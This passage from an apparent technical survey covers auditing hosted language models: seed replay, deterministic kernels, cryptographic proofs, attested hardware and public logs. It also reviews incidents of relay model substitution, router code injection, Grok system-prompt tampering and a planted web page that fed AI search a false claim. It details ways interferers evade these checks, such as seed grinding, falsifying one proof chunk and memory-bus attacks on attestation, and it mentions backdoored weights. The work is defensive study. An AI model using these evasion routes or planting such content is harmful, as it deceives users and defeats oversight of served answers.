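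Replay works well on the earlier example of draw selection, where the chance of a yes was 30% and favouring 100 of 1,000 people turned about 70 no answers into a yes and 70 yes answers into a no. Suppose the auditor has the original seeds, each answer is one token, and the temperature is 1. The difference between two independent Gumbel noise values follows the logistic distribution, so the auditor can calculate how large the gaps will be. About 95% of the improper yes answers and 90% of the improper no answers have a gap above 0.15, so replay would flag about 130 of the 140 altered answers and perhaps one of the 860 others.

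An interferer who knew the threshold could turn only about three of those 70 no answers into a yes without being flagged. The number of false alarms is less certain, because the honest gaps were measured on ordinary conversation, where most tokens are almost fully predictable. A question with a 30% chance of a yes produces more close calls, so the auditor would have to measure the honest gaps on such questions.

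Longer answers are harder to check because each token is another chance for a false alarm. Rinberg and colleagues found that their version of the score rated about 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B as maximally suspicious. If these tokens occurred independently, the share of honest 500-token answers with at least one would be

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 39\%.$$

The filters may explain this figure. In the runs by Karvonen and colleagues, the auditor's copy of the same model discarded about 0.1% of honest tokens when the hardware setup differed from the host's. Raising the threshold doesn't remove these false alarms, since a discarded token already has the highest possible score.

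Changing one word may not make an answer look any worse. The interferer can then let the model generate the rest normally with the correct seed. Every later token will match the auditor's recomputation, because the auditor's copy of the model also takes the altered word as input.

Rinberg and colleagues reduced false alarms by also checking each token's rank before noise or filtering. A token that fails the seed check is labeled "dangerous" if it ranks below a cutoff, such as eighth place, and "suspicious" otherwise. This helps against someone who smuggles data out through unusual words, but "approve" ranks first in the loan example, so returning it improperly would never count as dangerous.

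An auditor could instead decide beforehand which word states the decision and test only that word. This would bring the false-positive rate for a long answer close to the rate for a single token. But an interferer could lead the model to a different decision by changing an earlier word, and the word stating that decision would then match when recomputed.

### Removing the noise

If honest runs always matched exactly, one mismatched token would prove that the host had not followed the agreed procedure. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published kernels designed to make runs match exactly. They add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so other customers' requests no longer affect the result. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company used them to get identical outputs from 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

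Developers soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode based on these kernels for SGLang, another widely used serving program. vLLM also added a deterministic mode. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes similar kernels for both training and running DeepSeek's models, and reports minimal loss of speed.

Other measurements show a larger slowdown. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request for a deterministic answer forced the whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut the number of tokens generated per second by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why people mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification at the time. Its system generates text with fast kernels, checks it with a reproducible calculation, and goes back to correct any tokens that differ.

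*BlockLock* (2026) avoids special kernels by keeping the batch shape fixed, but doesn't guarantee the same answer for different batch sizes. *Vosti* (2026) formally proves, under stated assumptions, that serving software is deterministic. These systems all produce text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, found no evaluation of an equivalent fix for them.

Batch-independent kernels guarantee identical results only on the same type of chip with the same software. An auditor who wants exact matches therefore has to copy the host's setup. Karvonen and colleagues expect that auditors will still need statistical tests where hosts run custom software on a mix of chips.

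### A system for checking a company's own servers

Rinberg and colleagues designed a replay system for a company that fears an intruder has taken over its servers. The intruder wants to steal the model by hiding its weights in ordinary replies, but the system would also detect other changes to answers. One server logs every input, output and seed. A separate, isolated server replays a random sample, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

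The first security bound limits how much information an intruder can send in an answer that passes. If four tokens would pass at some position, the intruder can send at most two bits there by choosing among them. This holds even if the accomplice who reads the answers knows the seed.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the system cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of the original amount. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one day. The false-positive rate is listed as below 1% in the paper's abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions.

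The second bound assumes that the accomplice doesn't know the seed and that the intruder has little time to search for useful answers. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, the intruder can send about 0.02 bits per token. A 500-token answer can then carry about 10 bits, enough to pick one of roughly 1,000 versions. Without a seed check, the figure would be about 195 bits, or $2^{195}$ versions, based on the same model's average cross-entropy.

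The third bound applies to a stricter design, in which a trusted system releases each random number only after the server has committed to the previous token. The server then cannot look ahead to where a choice would lead. Rinberg and colleagues present this as their tightest bound, but for the same 2% of positions, their printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token. This is much looser than the second bound, so the formula appears to contain an error.

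These limits are much more useful against theft than against altered decisions, because a thief needs trillions of bits while changing a yes to a no takes only one. If a long answer has 1,000 acceptable versions, one of them might reach the decision the intruder wants. The limits don't rule this out, and Rinberg and colleagues did not test how often it happens.

### What the auditor has to trust

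The guarantees depend on several assumptions. The verification server must run its code correctly, which is easier to ensure if the server is simple and isolated from the servers it checks. The intruder must not be able to predict or influence which answers the verification server will replay. To prevent theft, the verification server must not become another way to leak the weights.

The logs must also be complete and accurate. An intruder could send a customer an approval while logging the denial that the model produced, and a replay would reproduce the denial exactly. If the intruder added a hidden instruction to the prompt and the log recorded the altered prompt as authorised, the replay would include the same instruction. An auditor can check the log against the customer's own record of what they sent and received.

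The final assumption is that nobody under suspicion can choose or influence the seeds. Without it, replay gives no protection against draw selection. Suppose the model approves a particular applicant with probability 66.5%, and the host wants that applicant approved. The host can try seeds until one produces "approve", which takes about 1.5 attempts on average, and log that seed. When the auditor replays it, the auditor's copy also picks "approve", with a gap of exactly zero.

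The host could favour 100 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example by generating 1,000 seeds honestly, checking which ones produce a yes, and giving those to the people it prefers. Every answer would replay correctly, and the seeds as a whole would look random. Deterministic kernels would not expose this, because they would only make the recomputed answers match the originals more exactly.

The host must therefore be bound to a seed before it can see which answer the seed produces. Rinberg and colleagues recommend using a trusted random number generator, tying each seed to its request, and combining the seed with a secret key so that an attacker cannot calculate the draws in advance. The temperature and other settings must also stay fixed, because changing them can change the answer even with the same seed.

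They also require a limit on restarts. If a host can discard an answer and draw a new seed, it can retry until it gets the answer it wants. If each attempt has a 30% chance of a yes, two restarts would raise a favoured person's chance to 66%. The log has to include the discarded attempts.

Letting customers choose the seed, as vLLM does, prevents the host from choosing it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that other hosts allow this so that customers can check their answers. But a loan applicant who could choose the seed might search for one that produces an approval. Rinberg and colleagues allow outside attackers to set seeds in their main threat model, but rule this out in a later list of assumptions. If neither side trusts the other, each could contribute a secret number and commit to it before seeing the other's, so that neither could choose the seed alone.

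## Proofs of computation, attested hardware and public logs

An auditor needs the weights to replay an answer, and customers of closed models never get them. With a cryptographic proof, the auditor can check a file that the host supplies, without needing the weights or a machine that can run the model. The proof can also cover the random draw, as long as the rule for computing the seed gives the host no choice over its value.

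### How a proof can be easier to check than the computation

The provider first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, which is a short string computed from them with a hash function. Nobody can feasibly find different weights that give the same string, so the provider cannot swap the weights later without publishing a new commitment.

The host then has to show that the committed weights produced the answer. Checking arithmetic can be much cheaper than doing it, as a test that Freivalds published in 1977 illustrates. Suppose a host multiplies a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix $W$ by a matrix $X$ with 1,000 columns and reports the result $Y$. Recomputing $Y$ takes 25 billion multiplications. An auditor can instead pick a random vector $r$ and check that

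$$r^{\mathsf T}Y=(r^{\mathsf T}W)X,$$

which takes about 35 million. If any entry of $Y$ is wrong, the two sides almost always differ.

This test requires the auditor to hold $W$. Proof systems avoid that by turning the numbers in the computation into polynomials. The host then reveals the polynomials' values at random points, along with evidence that the values match the commitment. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so a false polynomial will almost certainly fail at a point chosen at random from $2^{124}$ possibilities.

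The host also stores its numbers in an error-correcting code, which expands 8 million numbers to 16 million. Changing any one of the original numbers changes more than half of the encoded values, so checking a small random sample can reveal a single false number.

### Sable, a proof of a whole reply

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the company MoonMath.ai. Each proof covers a statement with five parts: the commitment to the weights $C_W$, the decoding policy (temperature, maximum length and stopping rule), the prompt $x$, the reply $y$, and a *nonce* $n_c$ (a 256-bit number the client chooses). The proof shows that the committed model, run on that prompt under that policy, gives exactly that reply. Without the stopping rule in the statement, a host could cut a reply short and still prove the part it sent.

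The seed is a hash of the other inputs:

$$r=\mathrm{SHA256}(\text{"seed"}\,\|\,n_c\,\|\,C_W\,\|\,\mathrm{SHA256}(x)\,\|\,\text{policy}),$$

where $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. For each token, the software hashes $r$ with the token's position to get a number $u$ between 0 and 1. In the earlier loan example, the model gives approve a probability of 66.5%, deny 24.5% and refer 9%. The answer is approve if $u$ is below 0.665, deny if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and refer otherwise. If $u$ is 0.8, the host has to return deny, because no valid proof exists for the other two answers.

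The host cannot search for a better seed if it controls none of the hash's inputs. One extra space in the prompt would produce a new seed, so the client has to check the proof against the exact tokens it sent, including any system prompt. The commitment has to come from a public registry and be in place before the client reveals its nonce.

A host can still refuse to answer until a client sends a new nonce that gives a draw the host wants. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send nonces only under an agreement that requires the host to answer. A loan applicant should not choose the nonce alone, because Sable's weights are public and the applicant could compute the decision in advance. The same problem arises with seeds in replay.

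### What the proofs cost

Solberg measured these times on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, with verification on a single processor core. Each sequence consisted of a prompt and 16 generated tokens.

| Model | Tokens in sequence | Proving | Verifying | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | 135 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 40.2 s | 346 MiB |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 26.5 s | 165 MiB |
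| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 20.2 s | 106 MiB |

For Qwen2.5-32B, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer with Solberg's own serving software. At rental prices, a 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents. If each of the bank's 10,000 loan applications used all 4,096 tokens, proving them all would cost $640 and take one card about 11 days. Proving a random sample of 459, the size calculated earlier for the case where 1% of answers are altered, would cost about $29.

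Such an audit would also produce very few false alarms. Sable replaces the model's rounded decimal arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so an honest host's answers always match unless an input pushes a number outside its allowed range, in which case the host cannot make a proof. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text.

But the whole-number model does not always give the same answers as the original. Its most likely next token differed from the original Qwen2.5-32B's at 13.7% of positions, although its MMLU score fell by only 1.4 percentage points. With Qwen3-32B, 54 of 1,319 mathematics problems went from right to wrong and 31 from wrong to right, so 6.4% of answers flipped while accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Adopting Sable to protect individual answers will therefore change many of them, and the auditor has to use the whole-number version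 as the reference model.

Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights. About 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. A *zero-knowledge* proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true, would avoid this leak.

Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about $2^{-103}$ per attempt, counting some computing work that each attempt requires. That figure holds only if every rule is correct. During development, a random search found false values that an earlier set of rules would have accepted, so Solberg added the missing rule and a test for it.

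Proofs used to take much longer for a model of the same size. zkLLM, published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a 13-billion-weight model's computation on 2,048 tokens. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster, partly because it ran on a newer card. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that claimed 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core, but the preprint didn't describe its experimental setup.

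### Proofs that leave out the draw

Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, keeps the weights secret and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on how clients can check matrix multiplications they delegate to a server, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. According to Solberg, a batch of 24 such prompts takes 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each.

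By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token and shows that the token was the model's top choice. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. Solberg reports that FlashProve does not check sampling. A host running the model at a higher temperature could therefore pick a favourable draw without having to prove that it sampled honestly.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, checks the sampling rule and is designed for closed models that run with ordinary rounded arithmetic. To reduce computation, the host proves only a random sample of its calculations and tokens. The sample is large enough to catch a host that breaks the rules on at least a set share $\sigma$ of them. Song assumes that a host might try up to $2^{64}$ times and wants its overall chance of success to stay below $2^{-40}$, so each attempt may succeed with a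 probability of only about $2^{-104}$. If half the items are bad, each check misses with probability one half, so 105 checks are enough. Song uses three separate samples, for a total of 315 checks.

At these default settings, a host could replace 249 tokens of a 500-token answer and pass every time. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and would still let a host change one word in a long answer. Song states that the system does not aim to stop small changes to the output, or a host that keeps trying new values for its own contribution to the randomness. The system defends against hosts that save money by using a cheaper model, but gives little protection against one altered decision.

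### Proving only part of one computation

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) also use sampling to reduce the work of proving, but they sample parts of a single model run. They divide the run into chunks, most of them about half a layer. The host commits to the numbers that pass between chunks (the seal) and only then learns which chunks it must prove. It must always prove the chunks that connect to the prompt and to the answer, so it cannot change the answer after sealing.

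For Llama 2 70B, there were 163 chunks. Leaving out the two that the host always proves, the auditor picked 3 of the other 161. If exactly one of these is false, the chance of picking it is 3/161, or 1.86%. With $b$ false chunks and $s$ picks, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-\binom{161-b}{s}\bigg/\binom{161}{s}.$$

| False chunks | 3 picked | 20 picked | 153 picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% | 95.0% |
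| 2 | 3.7% | 23.4% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% | nearly 100% |

An interferer may need to falsify only one chunk, by inserting false numbers at one point in the run and computing every later chunk honestly from them. If those numbers lead to an approval, the proof of the final chunk will be valid and show an approval. To have a 95% chance of catching the false chunk, the auditor has to demand proofs of 153 of the 161 chunks.

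A full proof like Sable's avoids this weakness because its error-correcting code spreads one false number across the data that the auditor samples. Lim and Yong point out that their scheme does not encode the run this way, so a false chunk stays in one place and the auditor finds it only if they happen to sample that chunk.

Repeated audits help only if the interference continues. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 independent audits of the same false step give a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 give 95%. An interferer who alters only one answer faces at most one audit. If 1% of answers are altered, with one false chunk in each, the auditor must check about 24,700 answers for a 99% chance of detecting any alteration. If each check were conclusive, 459 would be enough. The 70B proof took 1,259 seconds, so 24,700 such proofs would take one machine nearly a year. The test run allowed a sequence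 of at most eight tokens, and running the whole-number model took far longer than proving the five chunks.

Even these odds hold only if the auditor chooses the chunks unpredictably after the host seals the numbers. If the choice is computed from the seal alone, the host can slightly alter the numbers and reseal them until the choice misses the false chunk. With the 70B settings, this would take 1.02 attempts on average. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

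Even in the chunks that the host does prove, the rules for one kind of step accept a range of rounding errors, and Lim and Yong have not shown that every value in that range leads to the same answer. This matters most for an applicant whose approve and deny scores are almost tied.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower overhead. For Llama 2, the method added 0.97% of the model's running time for the host and 0.12% for the verifier. The host commits to the model's internal activations, and the verifier asks it to reveal some of them, concentrating on the layers that most affect the output. The cryptography guarantees that the revealed values are the ones the host committed to. The guarantee that the answer is right is only statistical, so the method does not give the same protection as a proof of every step. Baser and colleagues state that this guarantee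 depends on which values the verifier asks for.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation avoids the computation needed for a proof by relying on the chip's manufacturer. When a protected machine starts, its processor computes a hash of the firmware and software it loads. The chip signs this hash, called the *measurement*, with a built-in private key, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The signed statement can include a new number from the client, which stops the host from reusing an old statement, and an encryption key, which lets the client send a request that only that machine can read.

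The measurement identifies the loaded program but does not check any particular answer. It covers the weights only if the measured software checks their hash before using them. Similarly, it prevents the host from choosing the random seeds only if the measured software takes them from a generator that the host cannot influence. Even then, the software has to limit restarts, as in replay.

As Song notes, attestation shifts the client's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to keep secrets. Someone with physical access can defeat some of these protections. *Battering RAM* (2025) describes a device costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory and redirects protected memory addresses. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes equipment costing under $1,000 that records the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. The processors it targets always encrypt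 the same value at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns reveal information about the contents. The researchers used this to recover attestation signing keys, which let them forge attestations for unprotected machines.

Intel and AMD do not design these products to withstand such physical attacks. Attestation remains useful against an intruder working over the internet, who cannot attach a device to the memory. A dishonest hosting company owns the machines and can attach one.

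### Making sure that every user reaches the same software

Even a genuine attestation covers only one machine. A host could run the approved software on 999 servers and an altered version on one more, then send a particular person's requests there. An auditor who tested any of the 999 would find nothing wrong.

Each user's device could check the attestation of the server it reaches, but it needs to know which measurements to accept. If the operator supplies the list of accepted measurements privately, it can add one for a version made for a single person. A *public log* prevents the operator from doing this in secret. The operator has to publish the measurement of every version in a list that it can add to but not rewrite, and devices refuse to send requests to any server whose measurement is missing from it. The operator can still log an altered version, but researchers can then see the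 entry and ask what that version does. Users also need a way to confirm that they all see the same log.

*Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes such a design, which Apple uses for AI requests too large for its phones and computers. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public log and lets researchers inspect the software images. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

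The design also makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a particular server. An outside company relays the requests and hides the user's internet address. The device gains access with a single-use credential that does not identify the user, so servers are assigned without information about who sent the request. If an attacker controlled one of 1,000 servers and requests were spread evenly, a given request would have a 0.1% chance of reaching it. To reach one person reliably, the attacker would have to take over most of the servers, which would make the attack much more likely to be noticed.

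Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp in 2025. It also combines attested machines, anonymous credentials and an outside relay, and checks the server software against a record held by a third party.

Hiding the sender does not hide the contents of the request. A loan application contains the applicant's name, so software can treat one name differently without knowing where the request came from. The log helps here only if someone inspects the published software and finds the rule that does this.

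### When the declared program is itself the problem

Finding such a rule is harder if it is in the weights. Proofs, attestation and logs can all show that the declared program ran, but not that the program is free of interference. If a contracted trainer planted a backdoor before the provider committed to the weights, an answer changed by the trigger is the correct output of those weights. Sable would prove that it was computed correctly, an attested server would produce it, and every user would reach the same backdoored model. Lim and Yong note that a commitment fixes a particular set of weights, but someone still has to check that these are the weights of the model the customer was promised.

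The same applies to false information in the input. If the model reads a web page that someone has altered to change its answer, the proof treats the page as part of the prompt. Song lists the truth of such outside material among the things a proof does not cover.

A commitment does preserve evidence, however. If someone discovers the trigger years later, the provider cannot claim that the weights were different at the time. An auditor with access to those weights and the logged requests can then work out which answers the backdoor changed.

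## What audits and incidents in deployed services have shown

Most commercial AI services supply neither proofs nor attestations, so evidence of changed answers in live systems comes mainly from outsiders' tests and from faults that users noticed. Much of the testing concerns relays, also called routers or gateways. A relay decrypts each request before forwarding it, so it can read and change both the question and the answer.

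### Resellers whose answers match another model

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 where their developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. They also compared eight models at each of three popular services with the official versions.

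Researchers tried to identify the model behind each service using LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the cases where it was the advertised one. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the 11 mismatches on average.

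If a service's answers most closely match a model other than the one advertised, that is stronger evidence that the advertised model did not answer than that the closest match did. The models that two resellers sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but their distance from it was more than 1.5 times the distance between the official GPT-5 and its own stored profile.

The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. A customer who checked only the science score could easily have missed such a substitution.

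LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash as the right model at all three resellers, and the MMD test found no difference on mathematics problems. Yet the resellers' accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% for the official service. At each reseller, between 49.57% and 49.65% of answers agreed with the official service's. The resellers may have shared a supplier or setting, since these rates were so close, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A service can therefore pass an identity test and still give different answers on a subject the test didn't cover.

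### Cheap access and repeated tests

*KBF* (2026) identifies models by asking for numerical facts at the edge of their knowledge, where each model has its own consistent pattern of right and wrong answers. Its audit covered eleven relay platforms, with detailed results for 28 services on six of them. The test flagged seven of the 28 services, and six of those seven were Claude models.

Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive one on one. General differences between platforms cannot explain the gap, because each platform sold both versions under the same model name. But with only seven platforms, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time if the two price levels are treated as independent samples.

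In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked the relay and the official service each question five times. The test flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. The difference between the price groups is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

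Two relays answered about 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 99% to 100% for the official service. Another relay's Opus refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one. With those refusals excluded, the test found no difference.

The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine failed both times, five only the first time, and two only the second time, while 19 passed both times. Three of the five that failed only the first time had initial gaps below 9 percentage points, which random variation could explain. In the other two, gaps of 18 and 24 points shrank to 1 and 3 points. Miao and colleagues point out that the model a relay uses may depend on system load or service tier, so the results of a single audit apply only to the period in which it took place.

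One relay that charged the official price passed the first test for GPT-6 Astra and then fell 25 points behind the official service. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. Using an older model for some requests would produce this pattern, although Wu and colleagues do not claim to have identified such a substitution.

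The relays that passed may also have used substitutes. In simulations, the test always flagged a relay that sent 25% of requests for Astra to Claude Haiku 4.5. When the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from Astra's developer, the test flagged the relay only 4% of the time if it diverted 25% of requests, and 78% of the time if it diverted 50%. These detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers used answers from the same substitutes to choose the questions.

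### Questions that change on the way in

A relay can also change answers without changing the model by adding instructions to the customer's question. Wu and colleagues looked for signs of this in the number of input tokens each relay reported. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens. Three relays reported 4,416 to 4,418 tokens, and in each case 4,224 of those tokens came from stored text that the service was reusing.

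A long hidden instruction before every question would produce such a token count, but so would false accounting. One of the three services let customers see their balance, and it charged for the extra tokens.

Five relays reported at least 4,200 extra tokens for one of their models. All five failed the answer test in both rounds, and only one other relay did. Added instructions may therefore explain much of what looks like model substitution. Replies from one of the five contained traces of a coding assistant's instructions, so that relay may have wrapped every request in that software.

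Relays can also remove text. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured ten commercial gateways and found silent model substitutions, inaccurate bills and conversations in which the model had lost earlier information. The memory test used 25-turn conversations that gave the model a fact about the user, changed that fact midway and asked for it at the end.

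A gateway that silently drops old messages when a conversation exceeds a hidden limit affects only long conversations, so an auditor who sends single questions will never see the effect. The change is confined to particular inputs even if the operator made it only to save money.

### Relays that insert malicious code

The clearest evidence of hostile interference comes from Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies, about 2% of the total. The danger is greatest for *agents*, AI systems that take actions such as running commands, because an agent may run the inserted code before anyone reads it.

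To evade detection, two routers behaved normally until a request met a trigger condition. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an auditor with a limited set of test requests may see only the normal behaviour. The count of nine is therefore a minimum for the routers tested.

Wu and colleagues found no inserted code in 3,332 replies from their relays, even though they asked for code and installation instructions. This is consistent with the router study. If 2.1% of relays insert code, a random sample of 20 has a 65% chance of containing none that do. Wu and colleagues also chose relays that accepted credit cards or PayPal and had English websites, whereas Liu and colleagues bought theirs on marketplaces such as Taobao. The later tests used no real credentials and never executed a command, so they could have missed an attack triggered only by one or the other.

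Xie and colleagues report that all the customer-side defences Liu and colleagues tested could be evaded. They propose moving the part of the relay that handles text into attested hardware. The relay's owner could still choose the provider account and bill customers, but could not read or alter the messages. Their version has 851 lines of trusted code and adds about six milliseconds per request. It assumes the model provider is honest.

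### Vendors of the same open model

An open model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it, as the audits of Llama hosts found. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, published a comparison of how the model makes *tool calls*, the structured requests a model sends to other software, when different companies serve it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference version.

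Moonshot first measured this similarity using totals, such as how many replies contained a tool call and how many calls had the wrong format. It later switched to comparing the decisions request by request.

Suppose the official service and a vendor each call a tool on 1,000 of 2,000 requests, but only 800 of those requests are the same. The totals match, but the services differ on 400 requests. The newer measure combines the share of the vendor's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the vendor also made, and gives 80%.

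Moonshot has the original Kimi K2 model and a strong reason to find vendors who serve it badly. It also sells access to the model, so it competes with the vendors it rates. None of the measured differences shows that a vendor altered answers on purpose, since installation mistakes can have the same effect.

### Three faults at Anthropic

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes an accidental case, in which three separate faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers during August and early September.

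In the first case, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The error began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers caused it to affect many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. A fault like this affects a larger share of people than of requests, because each person sends many requests. At a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of at least one being misrouted. The harm was also uneven, because once one message in a conversation had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

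The second fault began on 25 August. An incorrect setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others received code with obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault also started on 25 August, when new code for selecting tokens exposed an error in the *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The error sometimes made the software discard the most likely token. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the code change on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another.

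The third fault affected how the software picked tokens, so replay with the original seed could have revealed it, but activation fingerprints could not have. Karvonen and colleagues cite Anthropic's experience as a reason for developing replay.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tried new versions on small groups first. It said its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell their complaints from the usual ones. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them to that day's server change.

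The routing error lasted about 30 days before Anthropic began to release a fix. A large company's monitoring had missed a fault affecting almost 1% of one model's requests. Anthropic attributed all three faults to its own software and settings, and the routing error is not evidence that anyone attacked the service.

### Unauthorised instructions at xAI

In two incidents at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, insiders changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to the model before a user's message.

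In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found an instruction to ignore sources that named Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had added it without approval and that the company removed it after users pointed it out. The instruction affected a narrow set of questions, so it would hardly have changed an overall quality score. Users found it within a week of Grok 3's release because they could get the model to show its instructions.

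In the second incident, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 and changed the bot's instructions, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Users and news outlets noticed the strange replies the same day. xAI published its explanation on 15 May without saying what share of replies was affected.

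Users noticed the May change to Grok quickly because it also affected answers about other subjects. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, they would have had far less reason to suspect tampering.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff watch for problems at all hours. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders inspect the official wording. But without something like attestation, they cannot confirm that the live service uses the published text.

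### A web page written to change one answer

An outside party can also influence an answer without any access to the company. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described an experiment in which he published a page on his website that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim when asked about the subject. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

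The demonstration had a harmless aim, but the page's author planted the false information deliberately. It worked on a question that almost no other page addressed, so the systems had little to compare the false information with. Answers about a well-covered subject should be harder to influence this way.

The companies' models had not changed, and nobody had broken into their servers. The page could take effect as soon as a system retrieved it, unlike the poisoned training documents in the planted-backdoor experiments. An auditor would first need a reason to ask about hot dogs, and would then have to check the source, because replay would not expose the false answer.

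### How the changes came to light

| Case | Kind | What exposed it | Time until exposure or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inserted by routers | Hostile | Researchers' test requests | Start date unknown |
| Resellers' and relays' different answers | Cause mostly unknown | Comparison with official services | Start date unknown |
| Anthropic's routing error | Accidental | User complaints, then an internal investigation | About 30 days until the first fix |
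| Grok's instruction about misinformation | Insider | Users who read the system prompt | Within a week of Grok 3's release |
| Grok's replies about South Africa | Insider | Users who saw replies on the wrong subject | Same day |
| False hot-dog ranking | Staged demonstration | The journalist who planted it | He knew from the start |

User complaints work best when a single reply is visibly wrong, such as an English answer containing Thai characters or a political comment under an unrelated post. A slightly worse answer is harder to recognise, and Anthropic's users took weeks to establish that something was wrong. In the loan example, each of the 50 people wrongly refused would see an ordinary refusal and could not know that the original system would have approved them.

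Staff have information that users lack, such as a list of recent changes, but they have to connect it to the symptoms. Anthropic knew about the complaints and the 29 August server change. It later used its records to calculate how many requests had gone to the wrong servers, so the evidence existed while the fault was active. Afterwards, the company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems.

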